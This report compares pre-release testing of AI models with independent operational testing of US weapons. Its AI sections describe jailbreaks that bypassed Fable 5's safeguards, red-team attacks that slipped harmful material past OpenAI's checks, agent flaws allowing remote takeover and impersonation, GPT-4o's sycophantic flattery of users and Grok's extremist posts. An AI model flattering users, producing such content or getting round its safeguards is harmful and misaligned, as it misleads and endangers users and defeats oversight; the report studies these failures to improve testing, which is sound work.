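It is unclear what tests xAI ran on the update, or how much the underlying model contributed to the problem. JNS reported that xAI had ruled out the model as the cause. But on the day of the company's apology, its owner, Elon Musk, wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt. In a post quoted by Maginative, he complained that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both explanations may be partly true, since the old instructions could have brought out tendencies the model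 had learned in training.

If xAI's explanation is right, a longer outside test of the model would not have prevented the incident, because the fault was in code that xAI changed later. The company reported more than five weeks of outside testing for Grok 4, which it released days after the incident, but that testing did not protect against an overnight change to the software around an older model.

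A short automated check after each change, using a sample of real posts that included extremist ones, would have had a much better chance of catching the fault. xAI had good reason to run one, because in May Grok had denied the Holocaust and kept returning to a false story about a "white genocide" in South Africa after what xAI called an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) also mentions Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users goaded into praising Hitler within a day of its release in 2016.

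### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards, went to the public. Three days later, Anthropic withdrew both after the US government barred it from providing them to foreign nationals.

Outside testers had plenty of time to test Fable 5's safeguards by industry standards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic had warned at launch that people would still find narrower ones.

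Amazon's researchers found a defect within days. It led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, promptly told the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June, and that they encouraged him to call Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted the administration, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

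Accounts of what happened the next day conflict. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that its chief executive refused (Fortune, 2026).

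The formal order arrived just after 5 p.m. and covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it blocked access for everyone. Willison (2026) was running a script that called the model once a minute, and the script lost access at 9:59 p.m.

A government order, prompted by the bypass, therefore directly caused the suspension. The bypass alone doesn't explain such a drastic response. Anthropic and the government had already fallen out over military use of the company's models. Officials were also unhappy about how many organisations had access to an earlier Mythos model, including a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Yet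 a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government knew about the release in advance and didn't object.

Officials insisted that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, also thought the government's response was out of line with Amazon's report, which Anthropic had shown her. The bypass looks minor on this evidence, though nearly all of it comes from Anthropic's side.

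Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day. Customers had been without it for more than 18 days, longer than most of the test windows that named testers have had.

A longer outside test might have found this particular bypass, but there would almost certainly have been others. Anthropic and the government also lacked an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with four criteria:

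- how much the jailbreak adds to what people can do with existing tools
- how many harmful tasks it unlocks
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone could discover or obtain it

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's bypass would score very low on the first of these. A shared scale would have given both sides something more specific to argue about in those 90 minutes, though it would not have forced the government to agree.

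### Security flaws in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in it. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have bypassed its protections, taken remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session, and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration of the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

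According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI used its early access to learn how the system worked and attacked the released version later. Customers were therefore probably already using the product when CAISI found the flaws. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms the work but gives no date for the discovery. OpenAI places both the release and the collaboration in July, so CAISI probably found the flaws within a few weeks of release.

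This is the one case where a longer outside test before release would plausibly have caught the flaws. CAISI already understood the system, and OpenAI needed only a day to fix the flaws. Other testers had also looked for vulnerabilities, including the research group FAR.AI, which found three partial ones in 40 hours, according to VentureBeat. CAISI first thought the flaws it had found were useless to an attacker and changed its mind only after further analysis, so a team with three days might have dismissed them.

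UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards is a better example of catching defects in time. It began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked them again. The two teams met about once a week. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some describing ways to get harmful material into or out of the system without triggering its checks.

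By the end, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to find an attack that worked broadly. It also set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. The institute had advantages that criminals lack, such as exemption from bans and access to the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models.

OpenAI doesn't say how many of the reports arrived before each launch, so some of these flaws may have been present in ChatGPT Agent when it came out. Still, everything the institute reported before August could improve GPT-5's safeguards. The work lasted about three months, far longer than testers usually get with a single model, because the two organisations hadn't tied it to one release.

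Pre-release testing requires an invitation. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out that UK AISI had none for Mythos 5.1, so it could no longer influence the safeguards before launch.

### How many failures a few days can produce

For failures that happen by accident, a rough estimate of the exposure is

failures = failure rate × conversations per day × days until the fix.

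Suppose a model fails once in a million conversations, people have a billion conversations with it a day, and the developer takes three days to fix the problem. The model would fail 3,000 times before the fix. A tester who had run the same model 3,000 times before release would have had a 0.3% chance of seeing even one such failure. These are round numbers and don't describe any particular company.

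Three days is optimistic for a failure this rare, because the count starts when the model goes live, not when someone notices the problem. If the developer needs 60 days to notice it and three to fix it, the total is 63,000. Because fewer people see them, rare defects can last much longer than common ones, especially if the victim sees nothing unusual.

Researchers at the security firm Radware found a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that could have let attackers take data from users' Gmail accounts. OpenAI launched the tool in February 2025, and Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) reported the fix in September. It is unclear how long the flaw had existed before it was fixed.

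The exposure in the main cases is only partly known:

| Defect | Time from going live to a fix or withdrawal | Known exposure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | About 3 days to a new system prompt, about 5 to the end of the rollback | ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | 16 hours | Public posts on X, number unknown |
| Bypass of Fable 5's safeguards | About 3.5 days | Hundreds of millions of people had access; Anthropic knew of no harmful result |
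| Flaws in ChatGPT Agent | Unknown; one business day after CAISI's report | No figure |

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly users. Most of them probably came to no harm. But if the model's flattery had led even one in 100,000 (an invented rate) to make a serious decision, that would be 5,000 people.

The formula works badly for security flaws and jailbreaks, because the harm depends on whether someone malicious discovers them. A flaw that only CAISI knows about harms nobody, even if millions of people use the product. Once attackers find it, they will try to trigger it as often as possible, so the average failure rate is no longer a good guide to the harm. Speed matters here because the developer has to fix the flaw before the technique spreads.

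### Does a late fix cost more?

Many software engineers believe that a defect costs many times more to fix if it is found late. They reason that one wrong sentence in a specification can lead to hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of instructions, and someone has to change all of them if the mistake is found at the end. The best-known evidence is in Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), which has a steeply rising cost curve based on large projects at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs in the 1970s.

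Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every later citation back to that book or to Boehm's related work. They often couldn't get the data behind newer figures. For example, engineers at Toshiba and IBM said that defects in large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much, respectively, to fix after delivery as early on, but they gave no raw numbers.

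Other evidence pointed to a much smaller effect. Boehm's own curve was flatter for small projects. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain non-critical defects took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours to fix late in a project. On a missile defence system with a million lines of code, design changes took about twice as much effort as changes made during coding and testing.

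Menzies and colleagues examined 171 commercial software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that late fixes did not consistently or substantially take more effort than early ones. They think late fixes may have taken more effort in the 1970s, when programmers used punch cards, and may now do so only in some kinds of project.

Teams on all 171 projects planned and recorded their work with the Team Software Process, which the employer of two of the researchers had developed. The researchers argue that the method mostly logs what a team does, but teams that keep careful logs may also be better than average at fixing mistakes. The study is good evidence against a universal law, but weaker evidence about any particular project.

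It also measured only the developers' effort, which is small compared with the harm to users when an AI model goes wrong. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day. Waiting another month would not have made the repair harder, but many more people would have taken the faulty version's advice. The number of people exposed to a defect is therefore a much better argument for longer testing than a fixed ratio between early and late repair costs.

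### Rollback, filters, retraining and open weights

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for everyone at once, whereas the makers of a fighter aircraft such as the F-35 have to retrofit each plane. The developer can usually choose between several kinds of fix, which differ in speed and side effects.

Changing the system prompt is the fastest fix. OpenAI did it within hours of deciding that GPT-4o had a problem, and it reduced much of the harm before the rollback began. But the prompt only steers what the model has already learned, which was Musk's complaint about Grok. A careless change can also cause a new problem, as xAI found in May.

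A rollback is the most dependable fix, provided the developer still has an older version without the fault. No such version exists if the fault has been there since the first one. A rollback also removes the update's improvements, and it can't recover stolen data or undo bad advice. OpenAI spread its rollback over about 24 hours to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

Filters block certain requests or answers without changing the model. Anthropic calls its filters classifiers and sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, which leaves a wide safety margin around dangerous ones. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead. The filter that Anthropic added after the Amazon report works well against that technique, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

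Later updates give an idea of how much these filters inconvenienced users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced a change that reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Users had been triggering the filters when they asked about topics such as lab results and symptoms.

The next month, with Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity, partly because it now let the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. So within three months of the suspension, Anthropic was allowing much of what Amazon's bypass had got Fable 5 to do.

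Retraining can remove the cause of a problem, but it can also change other behaviour unintentionally, as when a training update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The developer therefore has to test the retrained model again. If outside testers needed three weeks for that, users would have the defective model for those three weeks unless the developer had a faster fix. In practice, retraining comes after a rollback or a filter has stopped the immediate harm.

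None of these fixes is reliable for an open-weight model, because people can keep using copies they already downloaded and turn off any filter that came with them.

Open weights can't be recalled once released, so OpenAI checked before releasing gpt-oss whether a malicious user could retrain it to reach the company's "High" danger level in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. The outside review of this work took several weeks, and OpenAI gave its reasons for each recommendation it didn't adopt. Several weeks is a short time to spend on review when a mistake would be permanent. If GPT-4o's update had been an open-weight release, people could still be running it today.

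### Staged release and learning from use

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a small group first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. In the earlier illustration, a developer that gave the model only 1% of its billion daily conversations would see about 10 failures a day instead of 1,000, or 30 over three days instead of 3,000.

Staging the release prevents fewer failures if the developer has to wait for complaints to discover the defect. Suppose one failure in 100 leads to a complaint, and the developer needs ten complaints to recognise a pattern. Discovering the defect will take 1,000 failures under either kind of release. That takes one day with a full release and 100 days with 1% of the traffic. Staging reduces only the failures that occur during the three days of repair.

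Far fewer failures occur if the developer watches the small group closely. If it catches half of the failures there, it will have its ten cases after two days, when 20 failures have occurred. Another 30 occur during the repair, for a total of 50, compared with 4,000 in a full release that depended on complaints.

OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o was a small staged release, and it failed to catch the model's flattery because the company was watching approval ratings. OpenAI has since said that it will sometimes add an "alpha" stage, in which volunteers try a model and give direct feedback before launch. Their feedback should be more informative than a thumbs-up, but volunteers may not be the people most at risk from a flattering chatbot.

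Staging also gives other people time to prepare. When Anthropic introduced Mythos in April 2026, it gave access to 12 technology and financial companies, then to about 40 more, so they could fix their own software before attackers had similar tools. This is probably the best argument for a staged release of a model with strong hacking skills, because longer testing inside Anthropic would not have fixed the other companies' software.

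Trusted partners are much less useful for testing safeguards, because they have little reason to attack them and may not have the public version. Amazon was one of the first 12 companies, but its researchers found the bypass when they tested Fable 5 after its public release. Limited access also causes resentment among those left out. Foreign governments and companies wanted Mythos to protect their own systems, and Anthropic's attempts to include more of them helped damage its relations with Washington.

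Some facts about a model emerge only when many people use it. OpenAI said the sycophancy episode made it fully recognise how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. Testers could hardly have looked for harm in a use that nobody had thought much about.

Developers can learn from use more safely if they begin with strict limits, because early mistakes are then mostly annoying refusals. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic said that it had deliberately made the filters stricter than ideal and would refine them later. A company would learn just as much by starting with loose limits and tightening them after an incident, but other people would suffer for it. Learning from use does not excuse skipping a test that a developer could have run before release. OpenAI, for example, had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o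 for some time before the update.

### Reporting flaws

A developer can learn about flaws from outsiders only if those outsiders know where to report them. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the researchers they spoke to didn't know which channels existed, particularly at OpenAI and Anthropic. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, and the forms range from seven to 53 fields.

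The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, but those who receive a report don't normally pass it on, so the person who found the flaw has to fill in a different form for each company. Longpre and colleagues think the resulting confusion contributes to a poor reporting culture, in which many people post jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly.

Reporters enter the information once in the researchers' own system, FLARE-AI, which has six required fields and can send a standardised report to several developers and databases. The researchers want people to use their tool, but anyone can check their comparison by opening the forms. A single form would save reporters time and could get warnings to other developers sooner, though it wouldn't oblige a company to reply or fix anything.

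Amazon's report on Fable 5 went from a chief executive to the treasury secretary, a route few researchers could use. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

### Who bears the cost

GPT-4o's sycophancy harmed users more than OpenAI, particularly users who asked for advice when they were angry or unwell. OpenAI had some bad publicity and a few days of extra work. Nobody knows how many people acted on the model's advice, and most of those who did would have had trouble proving that it influenced them.

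Grok's posts harmed people who may never have used it, especially Jewish people who saw the posts on X or knew that others had. They couldn't have protected themselves by choosing a different chatbot. The ChatGPT Agent flaws would have harmed users whose accounts an attacker took over, and possibly the websites where the attacker impersonated them.

The suspension of Fable 5 was different because it badly hurt the developer itself. Anthropic lost more than two weeks of sales of its best public model while it was preparing to list its shares. Its customers lost a product that some had only just started using. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI developers and their business customers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality. The stricter filter also hindered programmers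 with harmless requests.

The developers' losses had little to do with how much harm the defects did. The bypass that caused Anthropic large losses had no known victims, while OpenAI lost little from a defect that reached a large share of its 500 million weekly users. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too much effort on defects that alarm a government and too little on those that do modest harm to many people. Outside testers can partly correct this if they choose what to look for, but much of their work before release focuses on cyberattacks and weapons.

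## Independent testing of military systems: rules, budgets and delays

The US military also buys complicated systems from companies that want to sell on schedule, but before one of the largest weapons programmes can go into full production, federal law normally requires a trial by ordinary troops in realistic conditions and a report to Congress on the results. An official independent of the people buying the weapon has to approve the test plan and write the report.

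Congress built up these rules over time. According to the National Academies, a 1971 law made the Defense Department start reporting the results of such tests. The department told each service to assign the testing to a command separate from the weapon's developers and eventual users, but those commands still belonged to services that wanted their weapons approved.

In 1983, Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office is inside the Pentagon but reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary. Senator Warren's office (2026) attributes the Senate's 91–5 vote to create the post to scandals over inadequate testing, involving M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests.

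### From requirement to production

A programme starts with a requirement, a service's statement of what the weapon has to do, such as how far a missile must fly. For about two decades, the Pentagon reviewed the most important requirements through a joint process called JCIDS. Particle.news' *Pentagon Scraps JCIDS to Speed Fielding as Navy Creates Rapid Capabilities Office* reports that the Pentagon has abolished JCIDS.

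Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still changing the design. The contractor and the service's programme office check whether the weapon meets its technical specifications, often one component at a time, and fix what doesn't work. The Director can advise on developmental testing but can't be responsible for it.

Operational testing is meant to show whether typical military users could use the weapon in combat. A radar that the manufacturer's engineers can keep running may be useless to a tired crew with ordinary training. The service's own test agency runs the trial, using a version close to the one the service will buy. An assessment based only on computer models, simulations or documents doesn't count as operational testing.

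U.S. law also requires survivability and lethality tests of major weapons before full production, under section 4172 of GovInfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. In these live-fire tests, testers may shoot at a vehicle to see whether its crew would survive. The defense secretary can waive a test of the complete system by certifying to Congress that testing it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical.

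The service first orders a limited number of weapons to test. This step, called low-rate initial production, also lets the manufacturer set up its production line. Under section 4171, a major programme can't go beyond this stage until it has completed initial operational testing and Congress has received the Director's report.

### What the Director can and can't do

| Stage | The Director's part | What others decide or do |
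|---|---|---|
| Planning | Approves the test plan and its funding in writing; sets the number of weapons to buy for testing | The programme pays for the tests from its own budget |
| Testing | Can send observers and see all relevant records | The service's test agency runs the trial |
| Reporting | States whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat | The defense secretary can add comments but can't change the version Congress gets |
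| Production | Has no vote | The Defense Department decides |

The law requires a report before full production but doesn't require a favourable one. If the Director finds a weapon unsuitable for combat, the department can still buy it, though Congress will know about the finding. Bertrand (2025) points out in *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing* that the office can't legally shut anything down.

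The Director has more power before operational testing than after it. A programme can't begin the testing until the Director approves its test plan, and it normally can't reach full production without being tested. A Director who thinks a plan is too weak can therefore hold up the programme until its managers improve the plan.

This power is weaker if the department needs the weapon quickly. The department can put a system into use, or make procurement money available, before the final production decision. The Director must then report as soon as practicable, so the report comes after the decision it might have influenced.

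PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, an unofficial copy of the current law, lists several protections for the testing office's independence. The president appoints the Director, with the Senate's consent and without regard to party. The Director can speak to the defense secretary without anyone else's approval, and the office is independent of the officials responsible for buying weapons. A manufacturer's employees can't help test its system except in roles they would also have in combat. But the president can dismiss the Director and only has to tell Congress why.

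### Faster routes with fewer tests

Some programmes now follow quicker routes. The best established, the "middle tier of acquisition", is meant to deliver new equipment within five years by skipping some of the usual steps. These programmes fall outside the Director's formal mandate, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Congress gave the testing office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them, but in February 2026 the office's oversight list included only 15 of these roughly 110 programmes.

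The office's staff told auditors they worried that the services could choose this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests, but gave no confirmed example.

Congress created another route in December 2025. According to PolicyRisk's *§4171 Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, programmes on this route don't need a traditional test master plan or an initial operational test. Instead, the service collects data throughout development and use and changes its tests as it learns. The government owns the raw data, and the Director has unrestricted access to it for programmes under the office's oversight.

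This suits software that changes every few weeks, because the results of one large trial would soon be out of date. The Director also sees problems earlier, when they may be easier to fix. But the Director can't require a particular test or approve the plan in advance, and so loses the power to delay a programme whose plan is weak.

It is unclear how many weapons will be exempt from the older rule. The new route covers any programme the defense secretary designates, as well as new programmes "relating to software and covered hardware", and nearly every modern weapon depends on software. The Pentagon had until mid-June 2026 to issue guidance.

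### The F-35: buying before testing is finished

The F-35 fighter spent 17 years in production before it completed the operational testing and reporting that the law requires for full production. Lockheed Martin won the development contract in October 2001 and first flew the aircraft in December 2006. The Pentagon ordered the first production aircraft in 2007, when nearly all the flight testing was still to come. Procurement officials use the term "concurrency" for buying production units before development and testing are finished.

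The reasons for it were understandable. The services wanted to replace ageing fighters, and partner countries had their own delivery dates. Planners hoped that computer models and laboratory tests would reveal most faults before flight, and that larger orders would make each aircraft cheaper.

The models missed important problems. In durability tests, for example, cracks appeared in structural parts of the F-35B, the version that can land vertically. Lockheed had to redesign the parts and strengthen aircraft it had already built. In 2012, Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting procurement chief, called the decision to start production so early "acquisition malpractice".

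By 2013 the Pentagon had slowed its purchases, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, still expected it to buy nearly 300 aircraft for about $58 billion before developmental flight testing ended. The programme estimated that retrofitting aircraft from the first ten production lots would cost about $1.7 billion, or around $6 million each.

That is about 3% of the purchase cost, so a defender of concurrency could argue that it was a fair price for getting aircraft years earlier. But the estimate covers only the changes themselves. It leaves out the time aircraft spend in repair, the limited combat use of early aircraft until they got later software and hardware, and faults discovered after 2013.

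GAO has long recommended that programmes show that their technology works and their design is stable before committing to large-scale production. It concluded that buying F-35s before development and testing were finished exposed the government to expensive design changes and retrofits. The Pentagon could have reduced this risk by ordering fewer early aircraft, although each would probably have cost more.

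Formal operational testing of the F-35 began in December 2018, and the Pentagon hoped to decide on full-rate production about a year later. The testers needed the Joint Simulation Environment, a set of linked simulators, to test the aircraft against threats they couldn't reproduce on an open-air range. The simulators were years late, and the testers didn't complete the 64 simulated missions until September 2023. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

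By then, Lockheed had delivered nearly 1,000 F-35s to the United States and other countries, including about 140 a year in 2021 and 2022. These aircraft all officially counted as low-rate production, so the law held up the official change to full-rate production for more than four years but did little to limit how many aircraft Lockheed built.

The Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s in July 2023 because the software for their upgraded computers wasn't ready, but Lockheed kept building them. Deliveries resumed a year later with an interim version of the software.

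It has become harder to find out whether the F-35 programme is improving. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) reports that in 2026 defence officials blocked the public release of GAO's annual report on the $1.6 trillion programme, for the first time in more than 20 years.

### Does testing cause delays?

A programme can be late because testing takes time or because a test showed that the weapon didn't work. Two reviews tried to measure how much delay the testing itself caused.

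In 2011, the testing office examined 67 major programmes with serious delays. Most of the delays had several causes, and the most common were problems with the weapons themselves or with how managers ran the programmes. Difficulties in carrying out tests, such as a busy range or faulty instruments, contributed to delays in only a small minority of programmes.

The office had an obvious interest in that result, and it also decided what counted as a problem with the weapon. If a missile can't hit its target, the delay is clearly due to the missile. But if the testers demanded more than the service had asked for, the programme's managers might reasonably blame the test.

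In 2015, GAO examined disputes between the US military services and the Pentagon's operational testing office. The office had overseen about 450 programmes in the previous five years, and the services reported significant disputes over about 40 of them. GAO studied ten cases in detail and found that the disputes had led to only limited cost increases and delays.

The services had good reason to report any complaints, so the low number is fairly convincing. GAO isn't neutral either, because it works for Congress, which created the testing office, and it uses test results in its own audits. Its review also can't show how much time programmes spent on tests that nobody disputed. Even so, both reviews suggest that operational testing is unlikely to be the main cause of late weapons.

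GAO found in its July 2026 assessment that major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to MeriTalk's *GAO*. Immature technology is one source of delay. Seven of the eight middle-tier programmes GAO examined closely still depended on technology that needed further development. Some of the middle-tier programmes GAO reviewed ended without producing anything troops could use, although the middle-tier route is supposed to be fast.

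Neither of the earlier reviews measured the delays that testing prevents. Without a test, a service may get its weapon sooner but then have to ground it for repairs, and the time lost would not appear in the records as a testing delay.

### How money and deadlines weaken tests

The programme pays for its own operational tests, so a manager whose development costs have risen has a reason to want fewer trials. The manager may also be tempted to save by buying fewer test weapons, because a missile used in a test is gone and a tank damaged in one may never reach a unit. The law therefore has the Director, rather than the manager, decide how many weapons a major programme buys for testing.

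A deadline has a similar effect, because operational testing comes near the end of development. If development runs late and the delivery date stays the same, less time is left for testing. Michael Gilmore, who led the testing office from 2009 to 2017, warned that the F-35 programme was dropping or postponing planned flight tests to protect its schedule. Postponed tests can still find faults, but by then the manufacturer has more aircraft to repair.

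Concurrency also made the F-35's operational test harder to prepare. The test aircraft came from early production lots, and Lockheed had to modify them before they were similar enough to the version the services would use. The early purchases were meant to save time, but the testers also had to wait for these modifications.

Test equipment can also be late or missing. The Navy uses a remotely controlled ship to test whether defensive systems can stop incoming missiles, so that no crew is put at risk. Collins (2026) reports in *GAO Urges Navy to Improve Operational Testing Processes, Infrastructure for New Vessels* that the ship is ageing and the Navy has no plan to replace it. GAO recommended that the Navy decide how to keep its ability to run these tests, but the Navy only partly agreed.

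The Navy also funds digital test tools one programme at a time. Each programme has little reason to pay for a simulator that later ships would share, so the Navy invests too little in shared tools. The delay to the F-35's simulators shows how much can depend on such tools.

Programmes can also get permission to depart from their test plans. The Director's annual report must describe these waivers and deviations, any concerns about them, and the department's response. Congress can use this record when it decides on funding, but the reporting requirement doesn't stop a programme from cutting a test.

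### The 2025 staff cut

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader*. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order also ended contractor support within seven days. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year, while Warren's office estimated that the testing office's budget was cut by almost 80%.

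He said an internal review had found redundant work that the law didn't require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, suspected retaliation. Bertrand reported that the testing office had recently added Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system, to its oversight list. Days later, representatives of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency asked to meet the office. Musk's company SpaceX was competing for a part in Golden Dome.

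A Pentagon spokesman denied that the cut had any connection with Golden Dome. The timing is suspicious, but the claim about motives comes mainly from unnamed officials and a political opponent. The effects of the cut are much better documented.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that some areas regained more staff than others:

| Area | Civilian posts, May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
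|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The May 2025 figures add up to 89, so the breakdown seems to leave out some of the 126 posts. By January 2026 the office had 45 authorised civilians. The cyber team was nearly back to its former size, while the land team was still about a quarter as large as before.

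The office also oversaw fewer weapons. Its list had between 237 and 266 programmes from fiscal 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes came off the list because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. The Army's new XM7 rifle was among the programmes that lost operational test oversight, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* (2025).

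The office's list of programmes shrank proportionally less than its staff. The office had about two programmes for each authorised civilian post before the cut and nearly six after it. With 45 posts, it still has almost four. These ratios exclude military staff and contractors, and the office lost much of its contractor support at the same time.

Staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, sometimes in fields they didn't know well, such as electronic warfare. They also lost access to test data held by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit contractor, for about two months, and their secure space for classified work shrank.

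Hegseth's reorganisation also damaged the office's standing. The civilian deputy directors had held a rank comparable to a two-star general's, which helped them in arguments with the services. The reorganisation eliminated their positions and gave their work to more junior staff who also had other duties.

GAO concluded that the cuts limit how broadly and deeply the office can oversee weapons. The staff it interviewed said weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. GAO didn't identify any such case, but a year may be too short for one to emerge, and the office now has fewer people to notice it.

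Congress responded in the same December 2025 law that created the alternative testing route. The defense secretary now has to request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's duties, including money for outside research centres, but the law doesn't specify an amount. Congress had also asked the office to report on the effects of the cut. The office missed the deadline and had still not reported by May 2026.

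### The reports disappear from public view

The Director has to send Congress a report on the previous year's tests by 31 January each year, but DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) is dated March. On 30 July 2026, the new director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of these reports. Readers now need a military identity card, which requires an FBI background check.

The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to piece together America's weaknesses from unclassified details. The concern has some merit, because a list of faults in hundreds of weapons is more useful to an enemy than any single entry. But most of the reports had been public for years, and foreign governments could easily have saved copies. POGO, a watchdog group, found that the files were still available through direct links on 17 August, and it has posted its own copies.

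Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) says the law requires the office to publish the reports online, but Section 139 is narrower. If the Director sends Congress a classified or restricted report, Congress must also get a version without distribution restrictions. The section doesn't mention a public website, but Congress could publish that version itself.

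Public access matters because the Director can't stop a bad weapon and depends largely on others to act on the findings. Congress will still get the reports and can refuse to fund a programme, but journalists and voters will have less information to use in pressing Congress to act.

### The critics' case and the reply

Hegseth's best argument is that delay is dangerous too. If the Pentagon waited for perfect test results, troops would have to keep fighting with old weapons, which may be worse than new ones with known faults. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025.

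This is a good reason to field some weapons early, especially in wartime, but a weaker reason to know less about them, because a commander can plan around a fault that testers have documented. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior defence officials accepted that the cut could speed up delivery but warned about the loss of independent oversight.

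Critics also complain that tests measure weapons against outdated requirements. Programmes take more than 12 years on average, so the threat may have changed since the service wrote its requirement. The Director can partly avoid this problem by testing against current threats, because the legal standard is whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. But a manager may then have to pass a test against threats that nobody asked the contractor to design for. If the enemy has new missiles, the test should include them, but the service should share the blame if the weapon fails.

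Complaints about the cost of testing are reasonable when several organisations repeat similar trials. Developmental and operational testers could save money by sharing more of their data, as the new alternative route requires, without giving up the Director's independent judgement. Hegseth said he wanted to remove duplicate work, but the Democratic lawmakers who wrote to him in August 2026 said the Pentagon had still provided no analysis to justify the cuts.

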